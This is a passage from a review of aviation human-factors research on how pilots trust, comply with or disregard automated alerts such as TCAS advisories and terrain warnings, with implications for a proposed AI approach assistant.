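Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 participants fly a simulated drone and monitor two gauges, each with its own aid. An unreliable aid on one gauge lowered participants' trust in the aid on the other, but with only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half of the system. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark raised the number of gauges to eight in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013). Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice describe the same arrangement in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an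 Aviation Task* (2013). One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven never made a mistake. Participants still complied less with the perfect aids' alerts and relied less on their silence, and false alerts lowered trust in those aids more than misses did.

Telling people about the aids does not seem to stop them from treating several aids as one. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) gave participants information and feedback about four aids. Performance improved, but the tendency largely remained.

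Distrust also spreads when people only imagine a failure. In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) asked 94 Americans online to picture an airline flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake reported less trust in the autopilot, the flaps and the landing gear as well. The participants were members of the public, and Rice and colleagues ask whether pilots' behavior would show the same loss of trust.

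Distrust of one alert may spread less to other alerts among pilots, because they train on each system separately and know which ones share sensors. When two alerts share a sensor, doubting both is good judgment. But the experiments justify checking, in any trial of a new assistant, whether crews become slower to respond to their existing alerts.

Nearby alarms can also raise the response to an alert. *Behavioral Influences of Proximal Alarms* reports that the response to one alarm, or people's confidence in it, ranged from 23% to 97% depending on how many nearby alarms were active at the same time. Telling people that the alarms were unrelated weakened this effect but did not remove it. A false STABILIZE message might therefore seem more convincing if it coincided with another caution.

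### Evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect

Commercial pilots do not always match their responses to the share of true alarms. Newlin, Bustamante and Bliss (2008), in *Alarm Relevance and Reliability*, had 20 pilots fly a simulated round trip between Washington Dulles and Boston with 20 cabin pressurisation alarms. The alarms were 60% reliable for some pilots and 80% for others. Both groups carried out the established procedure, but pilots responded faster and more often to alarms that were more relevant to the situation.

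In a thesis on the same question, Newlin (2008) reports that pilots trusted the more reliable system more but responded to both. Newlin and colleagues attribute these responses to training, which leads pilots to answer more alarms than the share of true alarms warrants.

Twenty pressurisation alarms in two flights is far from normal, and pilots may follow procedures more faithfully than usual when researchers are watching. The range of 60% to 80% also doesn't show what pilots would do if most alarms were false. Still, the experiment suggests why students may be a poor model of how pilots respond to some cockpit alerts. A pressurisation alarm has a checklist, but if an airline installs STABILIZE without requiring a response, its pilots are in much the same position as the students, free to decide each time whether to respond.

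In 2009 Christopher Wickens and other researchers reported that air traffic controllers who received many false conflict alerts in their real work showed no clear cry-wolf effect. Controllers can often check an alert against the traffic on their radar. They can also keep answering alerts even if they dislike them. According to Rein and colleagues, controllers generally think the conflict probe gives an unacceptable number of false or nuisance alerts.

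Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite driving studies in which false alarms reduced compliance. They also cite several simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with a warning than without one, even though its false-alarm rate was above 20%. A warning can therefore lose some of its effect through false alarms and still be better than no warning.

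Song and Wolfe also tested how precisely warnings need to be timed. Young drivers watched dashcam clips and reported on which side a hazard appeared. Three beeps half a second before the hazard helped them locate it about 0.2 seconds sooner than beeps as it appeared, but accuracy was about three percentage points lower than in a session without beeps. Even beeps a tenth of a second late were better than none. The experiment shows that drivers tolerate badly timed warnings, but it did not test false ones, because every clip contained a hazard.

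A higher false-alert rate may also leave trust unchanged because it barely lowers precision. Knocton and colleagues doubled the share of mine-free images that the aid wrongly flagged, from 12% to 24%, and found no difference in trust. Recall rose from 78% to 90%, and because half of all the images contained a mine, precision fell only from 87% to 79%. If 4% of the images had contained a mine, the same changes would have lowered precision from about 21% to 14%. Participants who were told about the false-alert rate trusted the aid more than the others did, which suggests that people object less to errors they expect.

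### Following wrong alerts and ceasing to check

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information. It can lead a person to act on a false alert, or to overlook a real problem because no alert flagged it. Complacency, or too little monitoring, makes overlooking a problem more likely.

In the joystick experiment, students whose aid was prone to false alerts agreed with 35% of those false alerts, even though they knew the aid would often be wrong and could read the gauge themselves. They were also slow to respond to true alerts. The scepticism that false alerts create does not reliably protect people from error.

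A more specific alert can mislead people more when it is wrong. Song and Wolfe describe earlier research in which a visual cue marked where a hazard would appear in a road scene. Drivers located hazards faster with the cue even if it was right only half the time, but their accuracy dropped drastically when it marked the wrong place. A cockpit message that named the wrong parameter could have a similar effect.

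Students with the miss-prone aid, by contrast, were not complacent. They caught all but 5% of the failures that it missed. But they knew to expect misses, and the aid was wrong 44% of the time when it gave no alert. At an airline where 4% of approaches are unstable, the SafeClouds model would be wrong about 2% of the time when it gave no alert, so a pilot who checked anyway would catch a miss about once in 50 checks.

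In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) trace the first experimental evidence of complacency to a 1993 study of non-pilots by Parasuraman and others. When participants monitored engine instruments by hand in a simple flight simulation, they detected over 70% of the failures. When automation took over the monitoring and they also had to track a target and manage fuel, they caught far fewer of the failures that the automation missed. The decline did not occur when supervising the automation was their only task.

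Casner and Schooler studied pilots during simulated approaches. The pilots followed a series of beacons at altitudes given by a controller and had to report their position along the way. At set moments, the researchers asked them what they were thinking about. When more of the flying was automated and the system needed nothing from them, pilots more often thought about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight. Gouraud and colleagues add that pilots whose minds wandered sometimes forgot to make the required reports. The automation in this experiment flew the aircraft, which an advisory system does not do, so the result shows how attention drifts during an approach but not how much a silent approach assistant would add to that drift.

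Incident reports support the link between over-reliance on automation and poor monitoring. Mosier and others examined reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in which they suspected over-reliance, and found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of them. The reports cannot show how common either problem is, because the database does not include flights on which pilots relied on automation and nothing went wrong.

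Complacency is also hard to reproduce in a short trial. Pilots who see an assistant miss several unstable approaches in one afternoon have good reason to keep checking the speed, but pilots who have flown with it for a year may have seen it miss only a few.

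## How pilots respond to collision and terrain warnings in service

Airline pilots have received automated advice from TCAS and terrain warning systems for decades, although these systems do not learn from data as the approach model does. The service record shows what crews do on ordinary flights, when no researcher is observing them, and it includes accidents in which a disregarded or silenced warning played a part. It is much better evidence of how often pilots depart from an alert than of why they do.

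Pilots have little discretion in responding to an RA. According to *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, they must respond to an initial RA within 5 seconds and to any later one within 2.5 seconds. They may disregard an RA only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre against it. Stall, wind-shear and terrain warnings take precedence over RAs. International rules make no exception for pilots who can see the other aircraft.

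RAs are also rare. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) reports one for every 6,567 flight hours in a year of European radar data. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every nine years. Few European airline pilots can have heard enough false RAs to become cynical about them the way students do in a laboratory.

### Five reasons for disregarding an alert

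A pilot may fail to act on an alert because they didn't notice it, misunderstood it, didn't believe it, thought it unnecessary, or followed another instruction instead. EUROCONTROL classifies these failures by the stage at which they occur: detection, interpretation, decision or execution. Not believing an alert, thinking it unnecessary and following a conflicting instruction are all decision failures, but designers have to distinguish them because they need different remedies. A pilot who tries to comply but responds late or too gently has not disregarded the alert, though this execution failure can look like disregard in the statistics.

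Misunderstanding is the best-documented reason for wrong responses. Before TCAS version 7.1, the most common resolution advisory (RA) was a spoken "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant a slower climb or descent. Some pilots climbed or descended faster instead. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus A319 that was climbing to 26,000 feet when its pilot responded to the RA by climbing much faster, through the assigned altitude. It passed 1.3 nautical miles from a Fokker 100 at the same height. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off".

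Learmount also describes a Boeing 767 crew who overrode an RA. A controller told them to climb immediately, and just afterwards TCAS issued an RA to descend. They climbed, while the pilot of a nearby A319 was also climbing, correctly following an RA. The two aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. A similar conflict between a controller's instruction and TCAS preceded the mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in July 2002.

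A pilot may fully believe an RA and still think it unnecessary. In 2011 the crew of a Finnair Boeing 757 continued to descend against a climb RA and reported keeping the other aircraft in sight throughout, according to the *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of EUROCONTROL's research. The other crew had followed their own RA to descend, and TCAS then had to reverse it to a climb. Relying on sight is dangerous because there may be more than one aircraft nearby. In *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international pilots' and controllers' federations, IFALPA and IFATCA, warn pilots not to assume that the aircraft they see is the one on the TCAS display.

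Pilots who disbelieve an alert doubt that the reported condition exists. EUROCONTROL's examples include corrupted data and a TCAS unit that tracks its own aircraft as an intruder. A crew may also miss a resolution advisory among other signals, especially because terrain and wind-shear warnings suppress the spoken TCAS messages. Pilots cannot report alerts they never noticed, so these are the hardest to count.

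If an aircraft keeps descending during a climb RA, its flight path is consistent with all of these reasons except, usually, misunderstanding. An investigator or airline would need other information to tell them apart, such as the kinds suggested in the table.

| Reason | Typical behaviour | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | No change in flight path and no comment | Cockpit voice recording; in a simulator, where the pilots looked |
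| Misunderstood | A prompt manoeuvre in the wrong direction | Control inputs in the seconds after the alert |
| Not believed | A search for confirmation, or silencing the alert | What the crew said; the position of the inhibit switch |
| Thought needless | Carrying on while watching the traffic or terrain | An interview soon after the flight; the visibility at the time |
| Overridden | Doing what a controller or another alert called for | Radio recordings timed against the alert |

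### The European radar study

The most detailed public count of responses comes from Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*. When TCAS issues an RA, the aircraft's transponder can send a message about it to ground radar stations. Michalski and Drozdowski collected these messages for 12 months in the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. They kept the 1,176 initial RAs that lasted at least 8 seconds, because pilots may not have time to respond to shorter ones.

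Method A, one of two used to judge each response, follows published industry guidance and uses the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the resolution advisory (RA). A climb RA calls for 1,500 feet per minute, with a tolerance of 300, so the aircraft must be climbing at 1,200 or more for the response to count as "followed". A smaller response is "not followed", a move in the wrong direction is "opposite", and one that overshoots the required rate is "excessive".

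After the first edition of the study appeared, experts objected that some aircraft could not reach the required rate in 8 seconds. Method B therefore compares the crew with a standard pilot, who takes 5 seconds to react and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity, changing the vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second. A crew that does as well as this, within the same tolerance of 300 feet per minute, is following the RA even if it has not yet reached the required rate. A response counts as "opposite" only if the crew has changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction since the RA began.

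The difference matters most for level-off RAs. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS tells it to level off. The standard pilot does nothing for 5 seconds, then reduces the climb rate by about 1,450 feet per minute over the next 3. Method A can label this standard response "opposite" because, at the 8-second check, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute when it should be level. The example is typical, as Michalski and Drozdowski found an average vertical speed of more than 2,100 feet per minute at the start of the level-off RAs they examined.

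The table shows both sets of results at 8 seconds, with percentages calculated from the published counts. The remaining few per cent in each row were excessive responses.

| Type of RA | Number | A: followed | A: not followed (too weak) | A: opposite | B: followed | B: weak | B: no response | B: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 57% | 18% | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% |
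| Descend | 122 | 25% | 65% | 6% | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 11% | 42% | 63% | 28% | 4% | 0.1% |
| All three | 1,029 | 38% | 24% | 34% | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% |

The table leaves out 147 of the 1,176 RAs. Three were instructions to maintain vertical speed, which the crews followed. The other 144 were instructions to avoid a range of vertical speeds, and the radar messages do not include the limit, so nobody could judge the response.

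The study's best-known result is that pilots flew 34% of RAs in the opposite direction. Drozdowski and Michalski's own article on the first edition said that in these cases the crew had increased the vertical speed when they should have reduced it, and IFALPA and IFATCA repeated the figure in their appeal to pilots. Method B does not support this. Under Method B, only one of 759 crews told to level off had changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction. Nearly all the others counted as "opposite" under Method A were slowing their climb or descent but had not yet levelled off. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many opposite responses, but they want recordings from the aircraft before deciding which method is better.

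The new wording of the level-off RA may also have helped. The study does not compare it with the old wording, "Adjust vertical speed", but a single clear reversal in 759 suggests that pilots no longer commonly misunderstand this RA.

The figures at 12 seconds, for the 1,004 RAs that lasted that long, also suggest that some pilots responded late. Under Method A, the share followed rises to 55%, and the share flown in the opposite direction falls by half to 17%. Almost all the improvement comes from level-off RAs, where the share followed rises from 43% to 63%. For climb RAs it stays at about a fifth (21%), and for descend RAs it reaches only 31%. Excessive responses more than double, to 11% of the total. Under Method B, which had already allowed for the time needed, the share followed hardly changes, at 54%.

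Under Method B, 63 crews had not responded to a climb or descend resolution advisory (RA) at 8 seconds. For 22 of them, the RA ended within the next 4 seconds. Of the other 41, 36 were still not responding at 12 seconds, 4 were moving the wrong way and only 1 had begun to comply. Lateness therefore does not explain why these crews failed to respond. They had either not noticed the RA or decided not to follow it.

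Pilots may also have learned that a conflict usually passes even when they ignore the RA, which prepares them poorly for one that does not. TCAS withdrew about a third of the climb and descend RAs between 8 and 12 seconds when crews had not responded (22 of 63), and about a quarter when crews had followed them correctly (22 of 85).

Michalski and Drozdowski looked separately at aircraft that passed within one nautical mile and 1,000 feet of each other after a single RA. The average vertical distance was greater when crews followed the RA. For climb RAs, it was 297 feet in the 17 encounters where crews did not respond and 625 feet in the two where they followed the RA. For descend RAs, the averages were 250 feet without a response and 393 feet with a correct one. There were too few encounters to determine the size of the effect.

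When TCAS changes its instruction during an encounter, it usually relaxes it. In 29 cases, however, the second RA called for a climb or descent, a faster one, or a reversal of direction, and crews followed only 9 of these correctly under Method A. Michalski and Drozdowski find this particularly worrying, because a stronger or reversed RA means the original manoeuvre is not working.

Airline crews followed RAs more often than business-jet crews (59% against 40% under Method B). Crews of aircraft registered in EASA countries were not clearly more likely to follow them than other crews. Even above 29,000 feet, crews followed only 14% of climb RAs and 18% of descend RAs under Method A, although pilots are thought to disregard RAs mainly at low level, where they are more likely to see the other aircraft.

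The radar data do not show why some pilots did not follow their RAs, because they do not record what the pilots saw, what the controller told them or whether they argued about the RA. Michalski and Drozdowski did not try to explain non-compliance. The tracking software also updates every 4 seconds and smooths the vertical speed, so the data do not give exact times for the start of an RA or the start of a response.

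### Why estimates of compliance differ

According to EUROCONTROL, earlier estimates of the share of RAs that pilots do not follow ranged from 1% to 35%. The airline association IATA produced the two lowest, 1% for Europe and 4% worldwide, by searching databases for key words. This method can miss cases, because a crew that responds weakly may never write a report, and a report may not contain the key words. The 35% estimate came from data collected on European en-route flights in 2011. Pilots flew at an inappropriate vertical speed in 21% of RAs, did not react in 11% and reacted in the opposite direction in 3%.

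*A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) is the largest analysis of US data. It covers 80,955 encounters between 2008 and 2016 that began with a climb or descend RA, recorded by 20 radars, mostly near large airports. Pilots responded to 56% of these RAs. Londner and Moss also cite an earlier US study that found 41% compliance with climb RAs and 59% with descend RAs, and a European study that found 59% for both types combined.

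The table converts all these figures to the share of RAs followed.

| Data | What counted as following | RAs followed |
|---|---|---|
| IATA databases, Europe | No key words suggesting otherwise | 99% |
| IATA databases, worldwide | No key words suggesting otherwise | 96% |
| EUROCONTROL's pilot survey, five years to 2017 | The pilot's own account | About 89% |
| European en-route data, 2011 | An appropriate vertical speed | 65% |
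| European study, 2009, climb and descend RAs | Not stated by Londner and Moss | 59% |
| US radar, 2008–2016, climb and descend RAs | At least 400 feet per minute the right way within 15 seconds | 56% |
| European radar study, Method B | What a standard pilot could achieve in 8 seconds | 55% |
| European radar study, Method A | The full required rate in 8 seconds | 38% |

Much of the variation in compliance rates comes from how compliance is defined. In the European radar study, crews followed 24% of the 270 climb and descend resolution advisories by Method A and 31% by Method B, but 73% if any clear change in the right direction counts. A regulator can learn little from an airline's compliance rate without knowing the definition used.

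The American definition requires a vertical speed of only 400 feet per minute, while the RA calls for 1,500. A pilot can also meet the definition without changing anything, for example if the aircraft is already climbing at 1,000 feet per minute when it receives a climb RA.

Response rates also depend on the kind of traffic. In the American data, 32% of the encounters involved aircraft approaching parallel runways, where pilots often have each other in sight and TCAS is prone to unnecessary alerts. Pilots responded to 45% of those RAs and to 62% of the others. Of the RAs they did not respond to on parallel approaches, 92% called for a climb, which would have meant a go-around. If the RA also required them to reverse from a descent to a climb, they responded only 7% of the time.

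Some of these refusals were within the rules. American pilots may decline an RA if they have definitely sighted the aircraft that caused it and can keep safely clear, so a low response rate in the US doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of violations. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US RAs came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet in altitude, which makes those RAs nuisance alerts rather than false alerts.

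In both the European and American data, pilots followed an RA less often when it opposed the aircraft's current vertical motion. In the American data, they responded to 29% of RAs that reversed the aircraft's vertical direction. In Europe, by Method B, crews followed 40% of climb RAs when already climbing and 25% when descending. Part of that gap may exist because a reversal takes longer, although Method B tries to allow for this. A go-around also reverses a descent, so pilots will probably resist a prompt to go around more than a prompt to slow down.

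An average response rate can also make an alert look more effective than it is. Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters, first with one average probability that pilots would respond to climb and descend RAs, and then with a probability that depended on the encounter. The estimated risk of a near collision was higher in the second case, because pilots were generally less likely to respond in the encounters where the risk without TCAS was greatest. The same problem could affect estimates of how many events an approach assistant averts. If pilots heed 40% of new alerts overall, but mostly the ones about minor deviations, the assistant will prevent fewer serious events than if they heeded 40% of alerts of every kind.

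### What pilots report about RAs they did not follow

EUROCONTROL surveyed pilots online to find out why crews do not follow some resolution advisories (RAs). The voluntary survey, supported by IATA, covered the five years to 2017 and drew 3,800 responses from 90 countries. About 36% of the pilots had experienced at least one RA, and about 15% of those had been involved in one that the crew did not follow or did not fly as commanded. The reasons therefore come from roughly 200 pilots. After allowing for pilots who had experienced several RAs, EUROCONTROL estimated that crews do not follow about 11% of RAs.

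Pilots most often disregarded resolution advisories (RAs) because they could see the other aircraft or avoided it visually. This was by far the most common reason, accounting for 45% of the RAs not followed. Another 15% ended before the crew could respond, and in 11% the aircraft was close to the ground. EUROCONTROL regarded about 38% of the cases as possibly legitimate, including those involving very short or false RAs, closely spaced runways, and conflicts with the safety of the aircraft. Visual contact was the reason in more than 70% of the remaining cases.

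Of the five reasons, "thought needless" covers most of the cases in which pilots admit to deliberately disregarding a warning. They accepted that another aircraft was there but judged that it was not a threat, so better detection by TCAS would not change their minds. A crew using an approach assistant would be in a similar position if they knew they were fast and expected to slow down in time.

The survey and the radar study seem to contradict each other. Pilots reported that the type of RA made no significant difference to whether they followed it, but the radar data showed far better compliance with level-off RAs than with climb or descend RAs. Of the RAs that pilots said they had not followed, 46% occurred below 3,000 feet, whereas fewer than 3% of the RAs that Michalski and Drozdowski assessed began that low.

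The most likely explanation is that the two methods catch different failures. Pilots remember deciding not to follow an RA, which is an easy decision to make near an airport with the traffic in view. They are less likely to notice or remember that they responded two seconds late or climbed at 900 feet per minute instead of 1,500. Radar data include these weak responses but don't show what the pilot decided. Differences in traffic must also play a part, since the survey was worldwide and the radar data came from core Europe. If EUROCONTROL is right that some 38% of the reported cases had a legitimate reason, pilots admit to disregarding only about 7% of RAs without a legitimate reason. In that case, most of the shortfall in the radar data is probably poor execution. Airlines can address that through practice, but persuading pilots that TCAS deserves their trust would do little to fix it.

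Because the survey was voluntary, pilots with an interest in TCAS may have been more likely to answer. Memories also fade over five years, and pilots are more comfortable admitting to visual contact than to confusion.

The survey found that no type of RA featured in recurrent training more than about 80% of the time, and the rarer, more demanding types, such as those that send an aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude, featured only about 30% of the time. Pilots whose instructors did not warn them that an RA was coming seemed more likely to react well in real encounters. Only about 5% of the pilots involved in an RA that was not followed had received no TCAS training in the previous five years, so a complete lack of training was not the main problem.

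Crews can also turn RAs off by selecting a TCAS mode that shows nearby traffic and gives only traffic advisories. Some pilots select it briefly on parallel approaches to avoid unwanted alerts. In a 14-day sample, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 696 of 122,068 airline flights reported this mode for at least 5 minutes above 10,000 feet. They think most of the crews had selected it by mistake, while some aircraft probably had a technical fault. Studies of how pilots respond to RAs miss these flights because no RA is issued.

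### Needless terrain warnings

Switching off the alert has been a more serious problem with terrain warnings. The FAA first required ground proximity warning systems (GPWS) in airliners in the 1970s (US National Transportation Safety Board [NTSB], 2018). Early GPWS measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly beneath it and how quickly that height was shrinking. It had no map and could not look ahead, so it warned late of steep mountainsides and could also sound on a normal approach over a hill, when there was no danger of hitting anything.

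Pilots who had heard needless warnings tended to look for the cause of a warning before pulling up. In 1991 J. L. DeCelles called this the "delayed GPWS response syndrome". Looking outside is a quick, sensible check on a clear day, but in cloud pilots can't see the terrain. The early GPWS gave so little notice that a few seconds of checking could use up all the time available.

TAWS, introduced in the mid-1990s, uses a stored terrain map, so it can warn earlier and is less likely to sound over harmless ground. But it still applies fixed limits that can conflict with how an operator flies.

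### Hageland Flight 3153

On 2 October 2016 a Cessna 208B of the Alaskan airline Hageland Aviation Services hit a mountain ridge near Togiak, killing both pilots and the only passenger. The NTSB's *Collision with Terrain* (2018) describes a scheduled flight under visual flight rules, which required the pilots to stay clear of cloud and see where they were going. They flew at about 1,000 feet above sea level, 500 to 700 feet above the ground. In the last four minutes the aircraft climbed towards the ridge, probably in cloud, and struck it at about 2,300 feet.

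The aircraft's TAWS gave alerts whenever it was less than 700 feet above the terrain in cruise. Hageland allowed its pilots to fly as low as 500 feet, so a crew could set off the alert while flying legally and within company rules. A switch in the cockpit silenced all TAWS cautions and warnings until someone pressed it again. The manufacturer advised against using the switch in normal operations, but Hageland let its pilots use it and gave them no formal guidance on when to turn the alerts back on.

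Investigators ran a TAWS simulation along the estimated flight path and found that the alerts, if on, would have sounded continuously for most of the flight. From this and the airline's habits, the NTSB concluded that the crew had "likely" inhibited the alerts for most or all of the flight. The inference is strong, but there was no direct evidence of the switch position or of what the pilots heard, because the aircraft carried no recorder of cockpit sound or images. *Hageland Aviation Cessna 208B Grand Caravan* (Frantz, 2018), a presentation by an NTSB investigator, adds that the crew of another Hageland aircraft, which left two minutes later on a similar route, had inhibited their alerts.

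The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's decision to continue into deteriorating visibility and their failure to make an immediate escape manoeuvre once in cloud. It listed routine use of the inhibit switch, and poor guidance on it, as a contributing factor. It did not find that the alerts would have prevented the accident, and a crew that had heard the warning for twenty minutes might well have ignored it at the ridge.

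These facts do not show that the pilots distrusted TAWS. They may have considered it reliable and still found it useless over ground they could see 600 feet below. The switch inhibited the alert both early in the flight, when it was needless, and at the end, when it was vital. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt thought pilots flying at that height had little choice. "They had to inhibit it," he said, as infotel.ca reported.

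In 2015, a sightseeing aircraft hit a mountain near Ketchikan, also in Alaska, killing all nine people aboard. The pilot had inhibited the terrain warnings, which AVweb's *TAWS Turned Off Before Crash* describes as a common practice in those mountains. The NTSB mentions several other fatal accidents in which pilots had done the same.

Hageland had no programme at the time for collecting and reviewing flight data, so it had no routine way to see how often its crews flew below the alert threshold. Even an airline with such a programme would miss the problem if it counted only responses to alerts and did not record when crews switched the alerts off and for how long.

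### The Sukhoi Superjet at Mount Salak

On 9 May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet 100 on a demonstration flight from Jakarta flew into Mount Salak, killing all 45 people aboard. Unlike the Hageland crew, its pilots certainly heard the warning. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee established from the flight recorders, in its December 2012 final report, that TAWS issued the alert "Terrain ahead, pull up" 38 seconds before impact and then "Avoid terrain" six times. The captain switched the system off, but tests after the accident showed it had been working correctly.

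The committee concluded that the captain had assumed a fault in the terrain database, which makes this accident the clearest example here of a pilot not believing an alert. The recorders captured the warnings and their inhibition, but the committee had to infer what the captain believed. Its conclusion also covers only this one warning, and does not show that the captain had little trust in TAWS generally or that earlier false alerts had caused the doubt.

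The committee's other findings help explain why a true warning could seem false. The crew did not know that there were mountains near their path, partly because of their charts and an inadequate briefing, so a database error may have seemed a more plausible explanation than high ground. They were in cloud and could not check by looking outside. A long conversation unrelated to the progress of the flight had distracted them, and they had not noticed the aircraft leave its planned orbit. The controllers' radar had no working low-altitude warning in that area.

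A pilot who sees STABILIZE while every instrument looks normal could likewise suspect the model rather than the approach.

According to a simulation that the committee cites, the Superjet's crew could have avoided the mountain by starting to recover as late as 24 seconds after the first warning, so an earlier warning would not necessarily have saved the aircraft.

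## What makes pilots willing to use an assistant

The Superjet captain switched off a working terrain warning, and the Hageland crew probably did too. Pilots may also switch off an approach assistant, so an airline needs to know before installing one whether its pilots want the help and will keep using it.

Pilots who like the idea of an assistant, or even try one, may not keep using it. A pilot may tell an interviewer that an assistant sounds useful, try it for a month, and mute it by the end of the year.

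| Stage | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Stated willingness | Answers in interviews, workshops and surveys |
| First use | How many pilots open the tool, or leave the alert on, in the first weeks |
| Continued use | How many still do so months later, including after a false alert |

Only some assistants let pilots decide whether to start using them. A diversion planner on a tablet does nothing until a pilot opens it. STABILIZE would appear unprompted, so the pilot would choose only whether to leave it on and whether to pay attention to it. Research on AI assistants has mostly measured how willing pilots say they are to use them, because pilots have few such assistants to use.

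### Asking pilots before building anything

Pilots who are asked whether they would like an AI assistant may not picture the product the developer has in mind, so their answers are of little use to the developer. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021) interviewed three test pilots and a former airline pilot for about 90 minutes each. The pilots pictured a single humanlike agent, a sort of artificial co-pilot, and judged AI by that standard.

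All four pilots interviewed were open to AI in principle. Their main worry was that it would become a burden when a flight got complicated, for example by giving alerts that no longer applied after a change of plan. One said that if a research prototype had been a human co-pilot, he would have thrown it off the flight deck. They brought up trustworthiness less often, mostly to say that they needed to know why a system disagreed with them. Four interviews are too few to show which concern matters more to pilots in general, but they suggest that developers should ask about workload as well as accuracy.

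For *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed seven pilots from German airlines and one fighter pilot who also test-flies passenger aircraft, for about two hours each. Each pilot first described a particularly difficult diversion to another airport, from their own experience or from simulator training, while the researchers drew a timeline. The researchers then asked what information the pilot had used and how they had chosen the airport.

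The researchers then demonstrated two mock-ups of a diversion assistant, using the case of a passenger with a heart attack. One ranked the nearby airports by criteria the pilot had set. The other only flagged points to watch, such as heavy rain on arrival. Finally, the researchers asked how the pilots would use each tool if the airport that looked best lay in a new no-fly zone the system did not know about.

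The interviews covered a real diversion before the product, which brought out needs that a demonstration alone might have hidden. Other developers could copy this sequence. Pilots prepare for diversions throughout a normal flight, so a tool that they open only in an emergency doesn't help with much of that work. Seven of the eight pilots thought the most valuable thing the assistant could offer was relevant information when they needed it.

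Preferences between mock-ups are less dependable. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, an early report on the same two designs, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that pilots seemed to prefer the unobtrusive hints. In the 2023 results, five pilots preferred the ranking, mainly because it looked less cluttered, and two preferred the hints. Half of the pilots saw little difference in what the two tools did. The two papers probably draw on overlapping interviews, so where they agree, they do not independently confirm each other.

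For an approach assistant, the equivalent first step is to ask pilots when they noticed that a recent approach was unstable and what would have made them act sooner. Comparing their answers with the flight recording would give a developer a first estimate of the share of alerts that would give the crew new information. Interviews alone would miss some of the need, because pilots cannot describe a problem they never noticed.

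### The SafeTeam workshops

SafeTeam held six workshops in April and May 2023 to collect the views of pilots, safety experts and airline staff. The team had already decided to build an approach assistant, so the discussions dealt more with how it should work than with whether pilots wanted one. Three airline captains, a helicopter pilot and a flight test engineer with a private licence also filled in a detailed questionnaire. All five came from the Turkish airline Pegasus or Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which were both connected with the project, so they may have been more favourable to the idea than most pilots.

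Participants thought the assistant could be useful at the end of a long duty day, or when a first officer hesitates to correct a captain. An automated call might be easier to accept because it would come from neither pilot. One participant's company had a high rate of stable approaches, but its crews seldom went around from the unstable ones. An airline like that might gain more from a prompt to go around than from help stabilising approaches.

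The workshops also exposed a conflict between pilots, who wanted few false alerts, and airlines, which wanted few misses. Participants warned that crews would come to distrust and abandon an assistant that gave too many false alerts. SafeTeam suggests letting users adjust the alert threshold, or optimising it for the "area under the curve", a measure of a model's performance across all thresholds. Optimising for that measure does not settle the conflict, because it does not favour any particular threshold. An adjustable threshold would satisfy more pilots, but those who most dislike being corrected could set it so high that they hardly ever saw an alert.

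SafeTeam's list of workshop questions included how good the predictions would have to be for pilots to accept them, and whether precision or recall mattered more. The published notes don't contain an answer to either question. The workshops support the view that false alerts put pilots off, but they give designers no numerical target.

Pilots also asked to be able to turn the assistant off, wholly or partly, so that nuisance alerts would not distract them. The Hageland accident shows the danger of allowing this without rules for turning the alerts back on. SafeTeam's requirements include a record of every override and muting, which would at least let the airline see how often they happen.

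### Why some pilots want a guarantee in advance

Seven of the eight pilots in the diversion study said they would use the tool only if they could rely on it. They were sceptical when the researchers suggested that it might lack some information, leaving them to judge whether its answer was right. "Do I have to do that every single time?" one asked. Another would not use such a tool at all: "Then it occupies me more than making the decision myself." Storath and colleagues say the pilots demanded guaranteed trustworthiness and refused to calibrate their trust during the emergency.

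Workload explains much of the refusal. A crew that is diverting has to inform the controller, choose a new route and coordinate with the cabin crew and the airline, and assessing the tool would be one more task. Pilots are also used to alerts they seldom have to question. In the 2021 interviews, one pilot said that "if any value deviated from normality, there would be a warning anyway". That assumption is usually safe for alerts with fixed limits, but it would be dangerous for the SafeClouds model, which has many misses.

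In the diversion study, however, six pilots said they would double-check the tool, and five said they would make their own decision before looking at its answer. This caution can be compatible with willingness to use the tool, because a pilot who already has a plan can compare it with the tool's suggestion in seconds. Judging whether the tool itself is working well that day would require information about its data and limits that nobody can look up in flight.

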